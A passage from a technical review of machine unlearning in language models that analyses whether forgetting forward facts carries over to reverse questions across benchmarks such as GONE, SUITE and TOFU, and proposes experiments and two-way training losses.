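|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 50.43 | 17.04 | 50.43 | 49.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.46 | 69.92 | 92.35 | 98.76 |
| NPO | 85.28 | 68.92 | 92.12 | 99.25 |
| Refusal training | 82.54 | 63.80 | 96.46 | 98.58 |
| Task vectors | 96.19 | 83.95 | 85.87 | 98.50 |
| PERMU | 77.00 | 56.51 | 88.19 | 85.95 |

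The task vector method subtracts the weight changes from extra training on the forget set. PERMU, the paper's own method, trains the model to answer as if it did not recognise the subject's name.

All the unlearned models did much better on the reverse questions than the retrained model. This could reflect weak carry-over, but measuring carry-over requires forward scores for the same facts and scores from before unlearning, and the paper gives neither. For example, the model might have scored 98 in both directions before gradient ascent lowered its reverse score to 84. Carry-over would then be 14/48, or about 0.3, if the forward score fell to 50. It would be 1 if the forward score also fell to 84, because the method would have removed equally little in both directions.

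Results on the benchmark's other datasets make the second possibility plausible. When the task was to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent left the score on the original forward questions at 73.24, compared with 39.56 for the retrained model. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the scores were 93.53 and 43.84. The researchers had adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models' general abilities comparable, which may have kept the unlearning mild.

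Questions that use another name for the subject ask for the same answer in the same direction as the original questions. If direction protected the reverse answers, these questions should score lower than the reverse questions after unlearning. But 11 of the 14 methods left them with a higher ROUGE-L score, which also suggests that direction does not explain why the reverse answers survive.

However, comparisons between the columns are uncertain. An unlearned model should have the same score for general abilities in all three tests, but *Erasing Without Remembering* reports 64.36, 68.10 and 66.11 for gradient ascent. The researchers may have run the unlearning separately for each test or used different retained questions.

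The retrained model's scores on the reverse questions and the other-name questions are identical to two decimal places on every measure, which would be very unlikely for two different sets of questions. The paper does not explain this. The researchers may have scored the retrained model once, on the facts behind both sets, or copied one row by mistake. Either way, 50.43 may not be the right target for the reverse questions.

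The large gap between the retrained and unlearned models suggests that fine-tuning taught the reverse answers. Because of the reversal curse, fine-tuning on the forward questions alone probably would not have taught them, so the fine-tuning data likely included both directions.

### Training on forward questions alone

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, come much closer to a direct measurement. They took real facts from Wikidata, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write questions about them, and used only forward questions for unlearning. They then tested the models on rewordings, reverse questions and questions that need two or three steps. The question-answer part of the benchmark has 180 forward questions and 110 reverse questions. They also collected commonsense facts, such as what an object is used for, but left these out of the strict reverse test because questions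 about them often have several right answers.

The forgetting score is 1 minus ROUGE-L recall, so a higher score means more forgetting. In the tables below, the retained score is ordinary ROUGE-L recall on unrelated facts, where higher is better. Dahal and colleagues do not calculate carry-over, but it follows from their figures. For NPO on Llama-3-8B, it is

$$\frac{0.209 - 0.096}{0.635 - 0.074} = \frac{0.113}{0.561} \approx 0.20$$

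The results for Llama-3-8B are:

| Method | Forward forgetting | Reverse forgetting | Retained score | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.728 | |
| Gradient descent | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.908 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.746 | – |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.445 | 0.591 | 1.40 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 | 0.514 | 0.47 |
| UL-DPO | 0.628 | 0.366 | 0.783 | 0.49 |
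| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.938 | 0.20 |
| In-context unlearning | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.273 | 0.63 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.698 | 0.68 |

The results for Mistral-7B are:

| Method | Forward forgetting | Reverse forgetting | Retained score | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.653 | |
| Gradient descent | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.608 | – |
| WISE | 0.758 | 0.697 | 0.222 | 0.66 |
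| AlphaEdit | 0.831 | 0.425 | 0.369 | 0.11 |
| UL-DPO | 0.833 | 0.598 | 0.725 | 0.40 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.981 | 0.532 | 0.606 | 0.23 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.834 | −0.06 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.50 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.839 | 0.27 |

The editing methods WISE and AlphaEdit also appear in the BAKE results. UL-DPO trains the model to prefer a different reply to the original answer, and in-context unlearning only adds instructions to the prompt. NEDS, the researchers' own method, combines NPO with training that preserves closely related facts. A dash means forward forgetting rose by less than 0.2, which makes the ratio unreliable. Gradient ascent on Llama would have a carry-over of 0.87, but only because it caused little forgetting in either direction.

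Gradient ascent on Mistral is the clearest case of one-way forgetting. The model lost almost every forward answer and did slightly better on reverse questions than before unlearning. At the other extreme, WISE on Llama caused more forgetting on reverse questions than on the forward questions it targeted. The remaining ratios lie between 0.11 and 0.68, and the median of all 13 is 0.47.

These figures have large margins of error. If one treats each answer as right or wrong, a score of 0.3 on 110 questions has a margin of about 0.09. The change in Mistral's reverse score after gradient ascent, 0.042, is well within that, so the negative carry-over is effectively zero. Given this margin, NPO's carry-over on Llama could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.37. For WISE on Llama, reverse forgetting rose by 0.10 more than forward forgetting, but the margin of error for that difference is about 0.13.

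Dahal and colleagues repeated the tests with fill-in-the-blank sentences. The carry-over for NPO was then 0.31 on Llama and 0.52 on Mistral, and for NEDS it was 0.63 on Llama and 0.31 on Mistral. For gradient ascent on Mistral, it rose from −0.06 to 0.13. Every method in the tables with a reliable ratio, except WISE, stayed within about 0.2 of its earlier figure.

The choice of model affects carry-over. With NPO, it was 0.20 on Llama and 0.50 on Mistral, even though the researchers used the same learning rate on both. The difference for NEDS is harder to interpret, because they used a learning rate five times higher on Llama. They had picked each method's rate to balance forward forgetting against the retained score, without considering reverse questions.

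All the gradient-based methods used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Jin and colleagues found that LoRA makes unlearning weaker. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, the score on ordinary questions after NPO was 64.3 with LoRA and 21.0 when all the weights were trained. Training all the weights might therefore change how unlearning carries over to reverse questions.

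### Damage, refusals and better-worded answers

A model's score on reverse questions can change for reasons unrelated to the forgotten fact. Scores on retained facts help identify these cases, because unlearning was not supposed to affect those facts.

With WISE on Mistral, ROUGE-L recall fell by 0.333 on reverse questions and by 0.431 on unrelated facts the model was meant to retain, so the carry-over of 0.66 could easily be general damage. AlphaEdit on Llama gave a similar result, with falls of 0.193 on reverse questions and 0.214 on retained facts. With WISE on Llama, recall fell by 0.349 on reverse questions but only 0.137 on retained facts, so general damage does not account for all of the loss on reverse questions.

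In-context unlearning mainly produced refusals on Llama. The prompt stated that the model's knowledge of the target was gone and instructed it to refuse any question about the target. The model refused 71.5% of the time, and its retained score fell from 0.728 to 0.273. Its carry-over of 0.63 therefore provides almost no information about the weights, which had not changed. NEDS reached a similar carry-over without refusals and with only a small loss on retained facts. This result is the best evidence in GONE that one-way training can lower reverse scores substantially.

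Several methods instead raised the retained score. NPO, for example, raised Llama's score from 0.728 to 0.938. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model new facts, so it probably changed how the model worded its answers. ROUGE-L recall would rise, for instance, if the model switched to fuller names.

If the wording of reverse answers also improved, that improvement could have hidden some forgetting. On Mistral, gradient ascent raised the retained score by 0.181. With the same gain and no forgetting, recall on reverse questions would have risen from 0.636 to 0.817. It reached 0.678, a shortfall of 0.139. For forward questions, the same calculation gives an expected recall of 0.928, compared with an actual recall of 0.015, a shortfall of 0.913. Under this assumption, carry-over is 0.139/0.913, or 0.15, instead of −0.06.

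With this correction, NEDS on Mistral rises from 0.27 to 0.41. On Llama, the original model already had a nearly perfect score in both directions, which left little room for improvement, so NPO's carry-over could be at most 0.33. The correction is crude because better wording may not help every kind of question equally. It suggests that some of the lowest figures are too low, but they are still well below 1 after correction.

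### Reverse questions and longer chains

When NPO was applied to Llama, forgetting spread much further to rewordings than to reverse questions. As a fraction of the rise in forgetting on forward questions, the rise was 0.87 for rewordings, 0.52 for questions with two or three steps, and 0.20 for reverse questions.

On Mistral, the original model already had a forgetting score of 0.582 on the longer questions, so the score could rise by only 0.418. NPO raised it to 0.998, but its forgetting score on the reverse questions was only 0.730. Gradient ascent reached 0.778 on the longer questions but did not affect the reverse questions. This resembles the results from model editing, where edits also carried over to chains of facts more easily than to reverse questions. WISE is an exception on both models.

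The kinds of answer may explain part of the difference. The answer to every longer question in GONE is a place or a language, and the answer to a forward question is often a city or country. Repeatedly training a model against the same place names could make it avoid them, and it would then fail the longer questions even if it retained the facts needed for every step. The answer to most reverse questions is a person, an organisation, or a film or other work, so this avoidance would affect them less.

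### What the reverse questions ask

The wording of the reverse questions probably lowers carry-over too. Dahal and colleagues describe their Wikidata relations as largely functional and give "capital of" as an example. That relation has one right answer in each direction, but the other six can have many right answers in reverse. They link works to performers, organisations to headquarters, films to directors and producers, and people to their citizenship or university.

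The researchers let DeepSeek-V3 add a description of the entity to the question so that only one answer would fit. Like Mei's date of birth, the description can be enough to identify the answer without the forgotten fact. GONE has no versions of these questions with that fact removed, which would show how often this happened.

Comparing the directions has two further problems. The benchmark has 180 forward questions and only 110 reverse ones, so the averages cannot come from exactly matched sets of facts. Mistral's reverse forgetting score was also 0.364 before any unlearning, although the researchers say they kept only questions that the original models could answer. Some of the answers behind that score may have been correct but worded differently, while others were probably wrong from the start and so could not be forgotten.

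### When probabilities give another answer

Dahal and colleagues also report the average probability that Llama gave to the correct answers. Forgetting is now the fall in probability, and carry-over is the reverse fall divided by the forward fall:

| Method | Forward probability | Reverse probability | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.943 | 0.920 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.995 | 0.954 | – |
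| Gradient descent | 0.878 | 0.896 | 0.37 |
| UL-DPO | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.80 |
| NEDS | 0.786 | 0.760 | 1.02 |

By this measure, NPO weakened the reverse answers almost as much as the forward ones, although its carry-over calculated from generated answers was 0.20. A probability can fall without changing the top answer, as in the birthplace example. NPO might have weakened the right answers by similar amounts in both directions, with another answer becoming more likely than the right one only on forward questions. In that case, 0.20 would understate how far the effect of training spread.

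However, the probabilities are hard to reconcile with the generated answers. After NEDS, the model's forward answers shared no words with the correct ones, yet it still gave the correct ones an average probability of 0.786. This could happen if the probability was averaged over tokens. For example, if the first token of a four-token name has a probability of zero and the other three have a probability of one, the average is 0.75, but the model would never begin the name. For this to explain the result, though, NEDS would have to suppress first tokens almost completely while barely changing the later ones.

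Gradient ascent gave an even stranger result: the average probability of the forget-set answers rose to 0.995. The paper attributes the poor separation between forgotten and retained facts to catastrophic forgetting of the retained ones, but their probability also rose, from 0.916 to 0.953.

The results for NEDS also conflict. In a separate experiment that replaced some of the related facts with random ones, the unaltered version of NEDS had a forward forgetting score of 0.062 on Llama. The main results give 1.000 for the same method and model, and even the original model scored 0.074. The experiment used a set of 400 questions, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it. Until someone repeats these tests, the exact figures for NEDS deserve little weight. The finding that forward forgetting often exceeds reverse forgetting is better supported because it appears with several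 other methods and on both models, but it is based on generated answers.

### Other benchmarks with reverse questions

RWKU tested inverse relations on real-world knowledge from pretraining in 2024, using reverse queries about famous people, although Dahal and colleagues call GONE the only benchmark to do so. GONE adds training on forward questions alone and separate scores for reverse questions before and after unlearning.

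SUITE, the benchmark from Peleg and colleagues, also includes reverse questions about real events and people, but its all-or-nothing scoring cannot isolate carry-over. A model that still answers only the reverse question gets the same failing score as one that still answers only a rewording of the forward question.

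## What a surviving reverse answer shows about storage

In several of the GONE results, a model stopped answering forward questions but still answered most of the reverse ones. Storing the two directions separately would produce this pattern, but the pattern is strong evidence of separate storage only if shared storage would rarely produce it.

If a reverse answer has a 95% chance of surviving under separate storage and a 10% chance under shared storage, someone who started with even odds should be about 90% confident in separate storage after seeing it survive. If the chance under shared storage is 70%, they should be only about 58% confident. These numbers are invented, but a reverse answer can survive without separate storage in at least four ways.

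### How a reverse answer could survive anyway

Unlearning may hide the forward answer without changing the stored fact. In the two-dimensional example, a single matrix gave William a score of 1 as Charles's son and Charles a score of 1 as William's father. Suppose unlearning leaves this matrix unchanged and trains the model to subtract 1 from William's score whenever a question names Charles. The forward score falls to 0 and the reverse score stays at 1, as they would with two separate matrices. If unlearning only hid the forward answer, it should reappear when a question refers to Charles without naming him, or after a little retraining.

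Unlearning may also weaken the reverse answer too little to change it. If the right answer outscores the runner-up by 2 on the forward question and by 5 on the reverse, an update that cuts both leads by 3 changes only the forward answer. If this explanation is right, the reverse answer's probability should fall from the start, and the answer should change if unlearning continues. NPO's results on Llama fit this pattern, since its carry-over was much higher in probabilities than in generated answers.

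A model that reasons before it answers might work out the reverse answer from the forward memory, for example by listing princes and checking whether each has a son called William. Because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, the check might succeed even if the model no longer names William when asked about Charles. If so, reverse answers should survive better when the model can reason first.

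*ShadowBench* (2026) reports a related effect in models unlearned with NPO and a retain term. When asked about popular people and organisations, the models often wrote the supposedly forgotten name in their reasoning and used it to connect one attribute to another. The benchmark's measure of this leakage was above 74% for popular names. For obscure names, the models connected the attributes without writing the name.

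Calderon and colleagues doubt that reasoning usually helps by deduction. Reasoning let models built for it recover 40 to 65% of the facts they could complete in the original passage but not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they could not complete. They infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find an answer it has already stored, although they note that deduction would also need some stored facts to work from.

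The question itself may reveal the answer, and the descriptions added to GONE's reverse questions might do this. Dahal and colleagues did not require those questions to mention the tail, so a question about a film could describe the plot and omit the director.

A retrained model shows how often this happens, because it should answer such questions as well as the unlearned model does. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without TOFU's forget set correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about that set, including some that seem hard to guess.

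### Unlearning the Challenger disaster from one side

SUITE's overall score mixes forward and reverse questions, but Peleg and colleagues also scored them separately in a smaller experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, using only direct questions, which name Challenger and ask for the fact. They then added reverse questions and indirect questions. An indirect question asks for the same answer as a direct one without naming the shuttle, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

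The first three columns give the percentage of facts that the model revealed in response to at least one wording. The last two give its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Other facts about the shuttle | All retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 46.9 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 | 40.8 |
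| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 39.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 23.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 47.1 |

RMU pushes the model's internal state in a random direction when the input is a forget-set question. PDU lowers the probability of the old answers within limits meant to protect retained facts. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model to refuse.

RMU is a clear case of suppression. The model still revealed 80% of the facts when indirect questions were included, so it had kept most of the forward facts and only failed to state them when a question named Challenger. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", even in questions on other subjects, but not to the word in lower case. The reverse questions don't contain the name because it is the answer, so the reverse score could stay at 100% without RMU having separated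 the two directions.

NPO and PDU are harder to explain this way. Their forward scores stayed fairly low on indirect questions too, yet the models still answered 92% of the reverse questions. Carry-over is about 0.1 for both, as separate storage predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because every reverse question has the same answer, Challenger, which a model that retains little more than a famous shuttle disaster could guess. The reverse answers could also have become much less likely without lowering the score, since one successful wording is enough.

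Weak forgetting is a real possibility here, as another experiment by Peleg and colleagues shows. They ran JensUn at several learning rates with training data that included reverse questions. At the lowest rate, the score for direct and indirect questions fell from 92% to 52%, while the reverse score fell only from 100% to 96%. Doubling the rate brought both scores to zero. Separate storage cannot explain why the reverse answers survived at the lowest rate, because the training targeted them too, though with fewer examples.

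### The forward answer in the middle layers

Another way to look for suppression is to examine the network before it answers. *Erasing Without Remembering* did this with two models unlearned by gradient ascent, Phi-1.3B on questions about Harry Potter and Llama-2-7B on TOFU. The researchers took a next-token prediction from each layer and recorded the rank of the right answer's first key word. Its rank rose rapidly in the middle layers. They conclude that the facts persist there and offer this as one reason unlearning fails to extend to reworded and reversed questions.

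The right word also ranked high in the final layers, which makes the finding less informative. If the model had recalled the answer and then suppressed it, the word's rank should have risen in the middle layers and dropped near the output. Gradient ascent had also removed little. Phi's ROUGE-L score on the Harry Potter questions was still 77, compared with 45 for the retrained model, so the middle layers may contain facts that the model had not forgotten. With PERMU, which lowered the score to 57, the right word ranked lower in every layer in the examples shown.

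The researchers traced only forward questions, so the result doesn't show how the model reaches a reverse answer. A clear case of suppression also wouldn't prove that the two directions share a record, because if unlearning changes no stored fact, the reverse answer will survive whether the model has one record or two. A surviving reverse answer supports separate storage only if the forward memory is gone.

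### Bringing the forward answer back

Retraining is a common way to check whether the forward memory is gone. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retained data lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to about 77%.

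Retraining on the forget set supplies the missing answers, so some recovery is inevitable. The slower improvement from retraining on retained or unrelated text is more informative. Xu and colleagues found that recovery failed mainly when unlearning had also ruined the model's general performance. In one case, the model seemed to lose the targeted material permanently without wider harm.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining cannot show what the unlearned model still knew, because it produces a new model. Its experiments changed only the prompt, adding phrases that emphasised the key words a model relies on when it answers correctly. This recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as random sampling of the model's answers did.

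The useful test for reverse questions would be to retrain one direction and see whether the other returns. The closest published result comes from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), which used texts containing the name pair "Anthony Mark". Llama-2-7B memorised the texts and then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. During retraining, "Mark" became more likely as "Anthony" did. Recovering part of a forgotten text can evidently help recover the rest, but the names stayed in their original order, so the experiment did not test reversal.

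Such recovery need not depend on the particular fact. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models that had unlearned TOFU answers recovered more after retraining on sentences of a similar form than on sentences about the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-topic sentences restored no answers, while the similar-form sentences restored some within a few updates. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material moved a network's weights back along the path they had taken during erasure. If retraining on reverse questions restored the forward answers, it might only have undone a general effect of unlearning. Comparing it with retraining on reverse questions about other facts would show whether this had happened.

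### How the fact was taught

The text a model learned a fact from also affects how well it unlearns that fact. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts in different ways and then made the models unlearn some of them. Their score compares how much a model forgot of the targeted facts with how much it forgot of the others. A score of 0.5 means the model forgot both at the same rate, and a higher score means more selective forgetting.

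When gradient ascent was applied to Llama-2-7B to unlearn facts about invented families, the score was 0.62 if each fact had appeared in one wording. The score was 0.56 if only the targeted facts had appeared in three wordings, and 0.63 if all the facts had appeared in three. Mixing several facts about a person into one passage lowered the score to 0.50, which means unlearning was not selective at all. Giving each fact its own sentence within the passage raised the score to 0.61.

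Facts taught in both orders are hard to compare with facts taught in one, because they will usually have appeared in more wordings, which could make them harder to unlearn however the model stores them. Weaker forward forgetting would then leave more reverse answers intact. Passages that state a relationship in both directions might instead leave fewer reverse answers intact, if they make the two answers harder to remove separately.

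Wu and colleagues did not deliberately vary the order of the names. Reid comes first in both their example sentence, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and its rewording, "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry", but Richard comes first in the passage about him. Their score for these facts also uses the probability of whichever part of the triple comes last, which is the word "father" in the first sentence and Richard's name in the second. The results therefore cannot show whether a model taught in both orders forgets the two directions together.

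### When both answers disappear

The opposite inference, that losing both answers means they were stored together, is no safer. In the Challenger experiment, carry-over was about 1 for gradient difference, JensUn and JensUn++. But gradient difference also more than halved the score on retained facts and cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 86% to 64%, so much of its reverse forgetting could come from damage to the whole model.

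JensUn and JensUn++ did little general harm, but accuracy on other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero. This suggests that unlearning either took the entity route, damaging everything the model knows about Challenger, or trained the model to refuse whenever the shuttle comes up.

Unlearning can also damage skills it did not target. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on random answers to make it forget skills. How much a skill suffered depended more on the skill than on the training data. For example, a model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions well, but gave random answers when asked whether one sentence follows from another. Simple probes could still recover the right answers from the models' internal states.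 Reverse questions might likewise be unusually fragile, so a fair test would also measure how far the reverse score falls after the model unlearns unrelated facts.

Separate forward and reverse records of a fact could still fail together if both depend on some of the same weights. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that facts with many strong links to others were easier to recall before unlearning but less likely to survive gradient ascent with a retain penalty. The correlation with survival was weak (−0.14 to −0.25) but negative in all eight combinations of model and subject. The proposed explanation is that these facts depend on weights that many forget-set facts also use, so unlearning changes those weights repeatedly.

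Changes to the output layer could also hide both the forward and reverse answers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts made the new answers more likely for every old question. Freezing the output layer during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy on old facts from 56% to 61%. Refusal training could work similarly, by making "I do not know" more likely after every question.

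### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use invented facts, so that the model knows only what the researchers teach it about them. Each fact could pair a person with a lighthouse. For example, Marit Oduya alone keeps the Skarnes light. The forward question asks which lighthouse Marit keeps, and the reverse question asks who keeps the Skarnes light. Both questions have one right answer and need no extra description.

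The researchers would teach one group of facts forward only, another in reverse only, and a third in both orders, using separate documents. Each name should also be the answer to another question, so the model has practised producing it. With 400 facts in each group, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. Some of the one-way facts should appear as often, and in as many wordings, as the two-way facts, because extra wordings can make facts harder to unlearn.

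Facts taught in only one order serve as controls. If forward training alone does not create the reverse link, as in the proof from *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, correct reverse answers about forward-only facts would suggest that the model inferred the answer or that the question revealed it. Reverse-only facts have no forward memory to unlearn. If training against their forward answers still lowers the reverse score, the likely cause is damage to the model's representations of the names or to the model as a whole.

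The main test would use the facts taught in both orders. One copy of the model would unlearn the forward answers, and another would unlearn the reverse answers. If forgetting carried over from people to lighthouses but not the other way, the difference would more likely come from the kind of answer than from how the model stores facts. A third copy would unlearn unrelated facts, to measure general damage. The researchers would also retrain models without the forward documents, without the reverse documents, and without both, to show what removing each should do. They would run every test twice, once letting the model reason before answering and once not.

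Relearning experiments would then test whether a model relearns a forgotten forward fact in fewer steps than it learns a new one. Psychologists call this difference "savings", and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) applies the idea to language models. They would also test whether, after a model has unlearned both directions, retraining it on the reverse questions brings back the forward answers. Because of the reversal curse, reverse training should not teach the forward answers by itself. If they return more than they do after retraining on other facts, some trace of them must have remained.

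| Explanation | Untargeted answer after unlearning the other direction | After losing both and relearning one | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Survives | The other stays lost | The targeted answer shows no savings |
| Shared storage, weakened by unlearning | Falls | The other returns for the same facts | Unrelated facts are unaffected |
| Shared storage, targeted answer suppressed | Survives | The other may stay hidden | The targeted answer shows large savings |
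| Shared storage, unlearning too weak | Survives at first, then falls | The other returns for the same facts | Its probability falls before the answer changes |
| Reasoning at answer time | Survives mainly when the model can reason | The other returns mainly with reasoning | The model can already reverse one-way facts by reasoning |
| Question gives away its answer | Survives | The other may never disappear | A model retrained without the fact also answers |
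| General damage | Falls | The other returns even after retraining on different facts | Unrelated facts fall as much |
| Refusal | Gives way to a refusal | The other returns once refusals stop | Multiple-choice questions recover the answer |

The reverse answer could survive because the model stored the two directions separately and lost the forward one, or because unlearning only suppressed the forward answer. The savings test, which compares relearning the forward fact with learning a new one, has to distinguish these explanations. Much faster relearning would not settle whether storage is separate, because a model with two records could also suppress one answer without losing it. The best evidence for separate storage would be a model that takes as long to relearn the forward fact as to learn a new one, but still gives the reverse answer at its original probability.

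Peleg and colleagues unlearned forward answers and then asked the reverse questions, but they used real facts that probably appeared in both orders in the model's training data. No published study appears to have unlearned reverse answers and then asked the forward questions, or to have retrained one direction to see whether the other returns.

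## Methods for removing both directions

To remove both answers, a developer can add the reverse questions to the forget set, so that training acts on each answer directly. Some other methods train only on forward questions and rely on the forgetting to spread to the reverse questions. Others involve finding related facts that would reveal the target and removing those as well.

### Training against both answers

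For a fact (h, r, t), let q_f be the forward question and q_r the reverse question. With gradient ascent, the forgetting loss then has two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(t \mid q_f)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(h \mid q_r)]$$

Minimising the first term makes "Prince William" a less likely answer to the question about Charles, and minimising the second makes "Prince Charles" a less likely answer to the question about William. λ sets the weight of the second term. NPO can replace gradient ascent in both terms, and developers usually add a retain term.

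This should work however the model stores the fact. If it has a separate record for each direction, each term weakens one of them, and if it has a single record, both terms weaken it. Results on learning also support using both terms, since the models in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* had to be trained to predict the source entity to answer reverse questions. Most results on editing support it too, though one edit was often enough to change both directions in the bilinear models that Kim and colleagues trained.

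The two-term loss also suits reverse questions with many right answers. For "Who was born in Taipei?", it targets only Mei's name, whereas refusal training would teach the model to withhold all twenty correct names.

### What happens to the name

The second term has a drawback that is easy to miss. For the fact that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, the reverse question is "Who wrote *The Shining*?" Its answer, "Stephen King", is also the answer to many questions that the model should still answer.

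The last step of a language model shows how the damage spreads. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state, s, by a vector that belongs to that token. Treat King's name as one token, n, and suppose that gradient ascent changes only the vector for n. After one step of size η on question q, the score for the name on some other question q′ changes by

$$\Delta z_n(q') = -\eta\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(n \mid q)\big)\; s(q)^{\top} s(q')$$

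The score falls whenever the two states point in roughly the same direction, which is likely when both questions ask for a novelist.

Suppose the model gives "Stephen King" a probability of 0.90 on both "Who wrote *The Shining*?" and "Who wrote *Misery*?", and training lowers the first to 0.01. If the overlap between the states is half the squared length of the first state, the probability on *Misery* falls to about 0.23, even though that question was never in the forget set. If it is a fifth, the probability falls to about 0.70. Real names have several tokens, so unlearning one name can also affect others that share a token. If the model learns to avoid starting an answer with "Stephen", it may also stop naming Stephen Hawking as the author of *A Brief History of Time*.

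The factor 1 − π grows as the answer becomes less likely, so gradient ascent pushes the name down hardest after the model has already stopped giving it. With NPO, the weight W removes most of this push once the answer is unlikely.

Training on forward questions can suppress their answers in the same way, but a forget set about one person usually spreads the suppression over many answers. Twenty forward questions about Stephen King might have twenty different answers, while their reverse questions all have the answer "Stephen King". Adding the reverse of every question therefore concentrates half of the training on one name.

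### Retain examples that protect the name

The most direct safeguard is a set of retain questions whose correct answer is still the name. The table gives examples for a developer who wants to remove only the fact that King wrote *The Shining*.

| Retain question | Answer | Damage it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Misery*? | Stephen King | The model stops giving the name at all |
| Who wrote *A Brief History of Time*? | Stephen Hawking | It avoids the first part of the name |
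| Who wrote *Dracula*? | Bram Stoker | It stops answering questions about authors |
| Who directed the film of *The Shining*? | Stanley Kubrick | It reacts to the title |
| In which state was Stephen King born? | Maine | It reacts to the name in a question |

The first and last rows would be wrong for someone who wants the model to forget King altogether. In that case, the developer has to accept that the model will also stop naming the author of *Misery*.

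SUITE has retain questions of several of these kinds. Its "lexical" questions use words from the forget topic in another sense. One asks which carmaker produces the Challenger. Such questions might be needed because Peleg and colleagues found that models failed on them after training that included "Challenger" only in the forget set. The model trained with JensUn inserted the "No" from its refusal into its answers to six of ten such questions, and the model trained with RMU produced gibberish on all ten. These failures came from forward training, in which the name was part of the question.

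However, there is little evidence that lexical questions prevent the damage. Accuracy on the held-out lexical questions was 68% when JensUn++'s training data left out lexical questions, 62% when it included them, and 70% for the original model. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the retained facts about the shuttle already protected the word. Their printed examples also nearly always put "Challenger" in the question, so they barely test whether a model can still produce the name as an answer, which is the ability that reverse training could damage.

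### Forward-only and two-way training compared

The same paper appears to have the closest published comparison of forward-only and two-way forget sets. The forward-only results come from the Challenger experiment described earlier. Peleg and colleagues also trained the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the full SUITE training data, which adds reverse questions. The table covers the three methods that had left nearly all the reverse answers in place. Each cell gives the percentage after forward-only training, then after SUITE training.

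| Method | Facts revealed by direct or indirect questions | Facts revealed by reverse questions | Accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 24 → 20 | 92 → 24 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 46.9 → 49.8 |

The comparison is confounded because SUITE also has a larger and more varied retain set, and because the forward-only runs lasted for 10 passes over the data, while the paper's standard is 20. Peleg and colleagues tested removing several kinds of retain question, but not removing the reverse questions alone. The reverse questions are still the most likely cause of the change. With PDU, the reverse score fell by 68 points, but the model revealed almost as many facts as before when asked direct or indirect questions, so longer training had not made forgetting much stronger in general.

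Retained accuracy rose for PDU and RMU and fell by one point for NPO, though the better retain set may have hidden a drop caused by the reverse questions.

RMU's failure probably reflects its reliance on a single word, since the reverse questions have only descriptions of the disaster in common.

Two-way training can fail with other methods too. Models trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, still revealed 64 to 76% of the facts in reverse at the four learning rates the researchers tried. PDU removed every reverse answer, but only at a learning rate that damaged the model's ordinary answers. A judge model compared the ordinary answers with the original model's, on a scale where 50 means equally good. PDU models scored 39.9 at the learning rate used in the table and 17.7 at the one that removed every reverse answer.

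One reason may be that SUITE gives the reverse direction little weight. For the Challenger topic, its forget set has 375 forward examples and 75 reverse ones, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0.2. Raising λ might remove more reverse answers, but it would also train the model more strongly against producing the name.

SUITE also orders its examples to pair each forget example with a retain example of the same form, so that the model cannot distinguish them by their wording. Without this pairing, PDU's reverse score rose from 24% to 60%, and NPO's rose from zero to 12%.

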